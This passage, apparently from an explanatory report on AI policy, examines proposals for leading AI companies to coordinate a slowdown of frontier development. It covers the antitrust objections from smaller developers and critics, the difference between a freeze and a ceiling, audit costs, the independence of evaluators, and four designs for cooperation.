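Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

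Congress could set limits itself, but had not done so by 4 December. One of the three major proposals then before it, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller developers objected at once. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders'. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that whoever had the best model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers.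 Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals who were shut out would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also proposed a way to hold safety talks. The Trump administration, which has little else in common with these critics, called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) also uses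 the word "cartel".

How far a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who has to slow down and how. If a company with a six-month lead pauses alone for six months, its rival catches up. In a freeze, where both pause, the rival is still six months behind when they restart. Under a ceiling like the one OpenAI proposed, the leader stops when it reaches the limit, and the rival can catch up. Bellamy's objection therefore applies much less to a ceiling than to a freeze. The leaders would still have more money and customers, though, and the companies would be level when the ceiling rose. In race models, competition is most reckless when companies are level.

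A pact that bound only the leaders would help smaller companies, but it would not keep anyone safe for long, because those companies would soon build equally dangerous models. The leaders therefore have a good safety reason to want their rivals bound too, as well as a commercial one. Il Foglio compares them to the "Bootleggers and Baptists" of the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol for profit and Baptists supported them on principle.

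Audits can also favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. An audit costing $20 million would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by basing requirements on a company's revenue and resources, as the Frontier Act, introduced in July, would do. But a small company with a dangerous model might then face lighter checks than a large company with a safe one.

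Other critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, a group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. An evaluator with access to every developer would learn a lot about their unreleased models, so smaller companies have reason to care who the evaluator is.

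A lasting cartel may be unlikely. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, argues that technology executives are too competitive to form one and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join. If Meta stayed out, customers could switch to its models, and the other companies could not hold back progress for long. This competition would protect subscribers but defeat the purpose of the pact. An American antitrust exemption would not bind Chinese developers either.

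Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the company that is winning it to set the pace. Amodei partly agrees, and has written that the most effective method is regulation covering every American frontier company, including unwilling ones. The two therefore disagree less about a public rule than about how far to trust the companies before there is one. Sacks opposes a public rule. According to Kahn, he told Amodei that a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

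### Four ways to cooperate

The companies' options differ in how much legal protection they need and how they affect newcomers.

| Design | Likely treatment in court | Exemption needed? | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety information | Rule of reason | Usually not | Little, if everyone can see it |
| Shared safety standards | Rule of reason | Usually not | Can shut them out if leaders write the standards |
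| Government rule for every developer | Legal, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | No | Fixed costs weigh more on small companies |
| Private pact on speed | Possibly illegal per se | Yes | A freeze keeps them behind; a ceiling lets them catch up |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results without an antitrust exemption. Such exchanges carry more antitrust risk if the companies also discuss prices or release dates. Excluding others can also create risk. AI Central cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act because only its members could use Claude Mythos Preview. In 2015, Congress passed a law that let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

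Standards are easier to abuse. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with 230 recruits to vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could not escape antitrust liability by calling this lobbying. AI companies that jointly set a safety threshold could likewise choose one that their own models pass and a competitor's does not, even if they sincerely believe in the threshold.

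Of the four, only a private pact on speed clearly needs an exemption, and only Congress can grant one that reliably stops lawsuits. But if Congress is willing to act, it could set the limit itself, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution. An exemption might be easier to pass because it would leave the technical details to the companies. Leaving them those details is also dangerous, and Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

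Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Felstead had recommended new guidance in March, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Such guidance could reassure companies that want to share test results or write standards. But federal guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, and it would give little protection to an agreement on how fast to develop AI.
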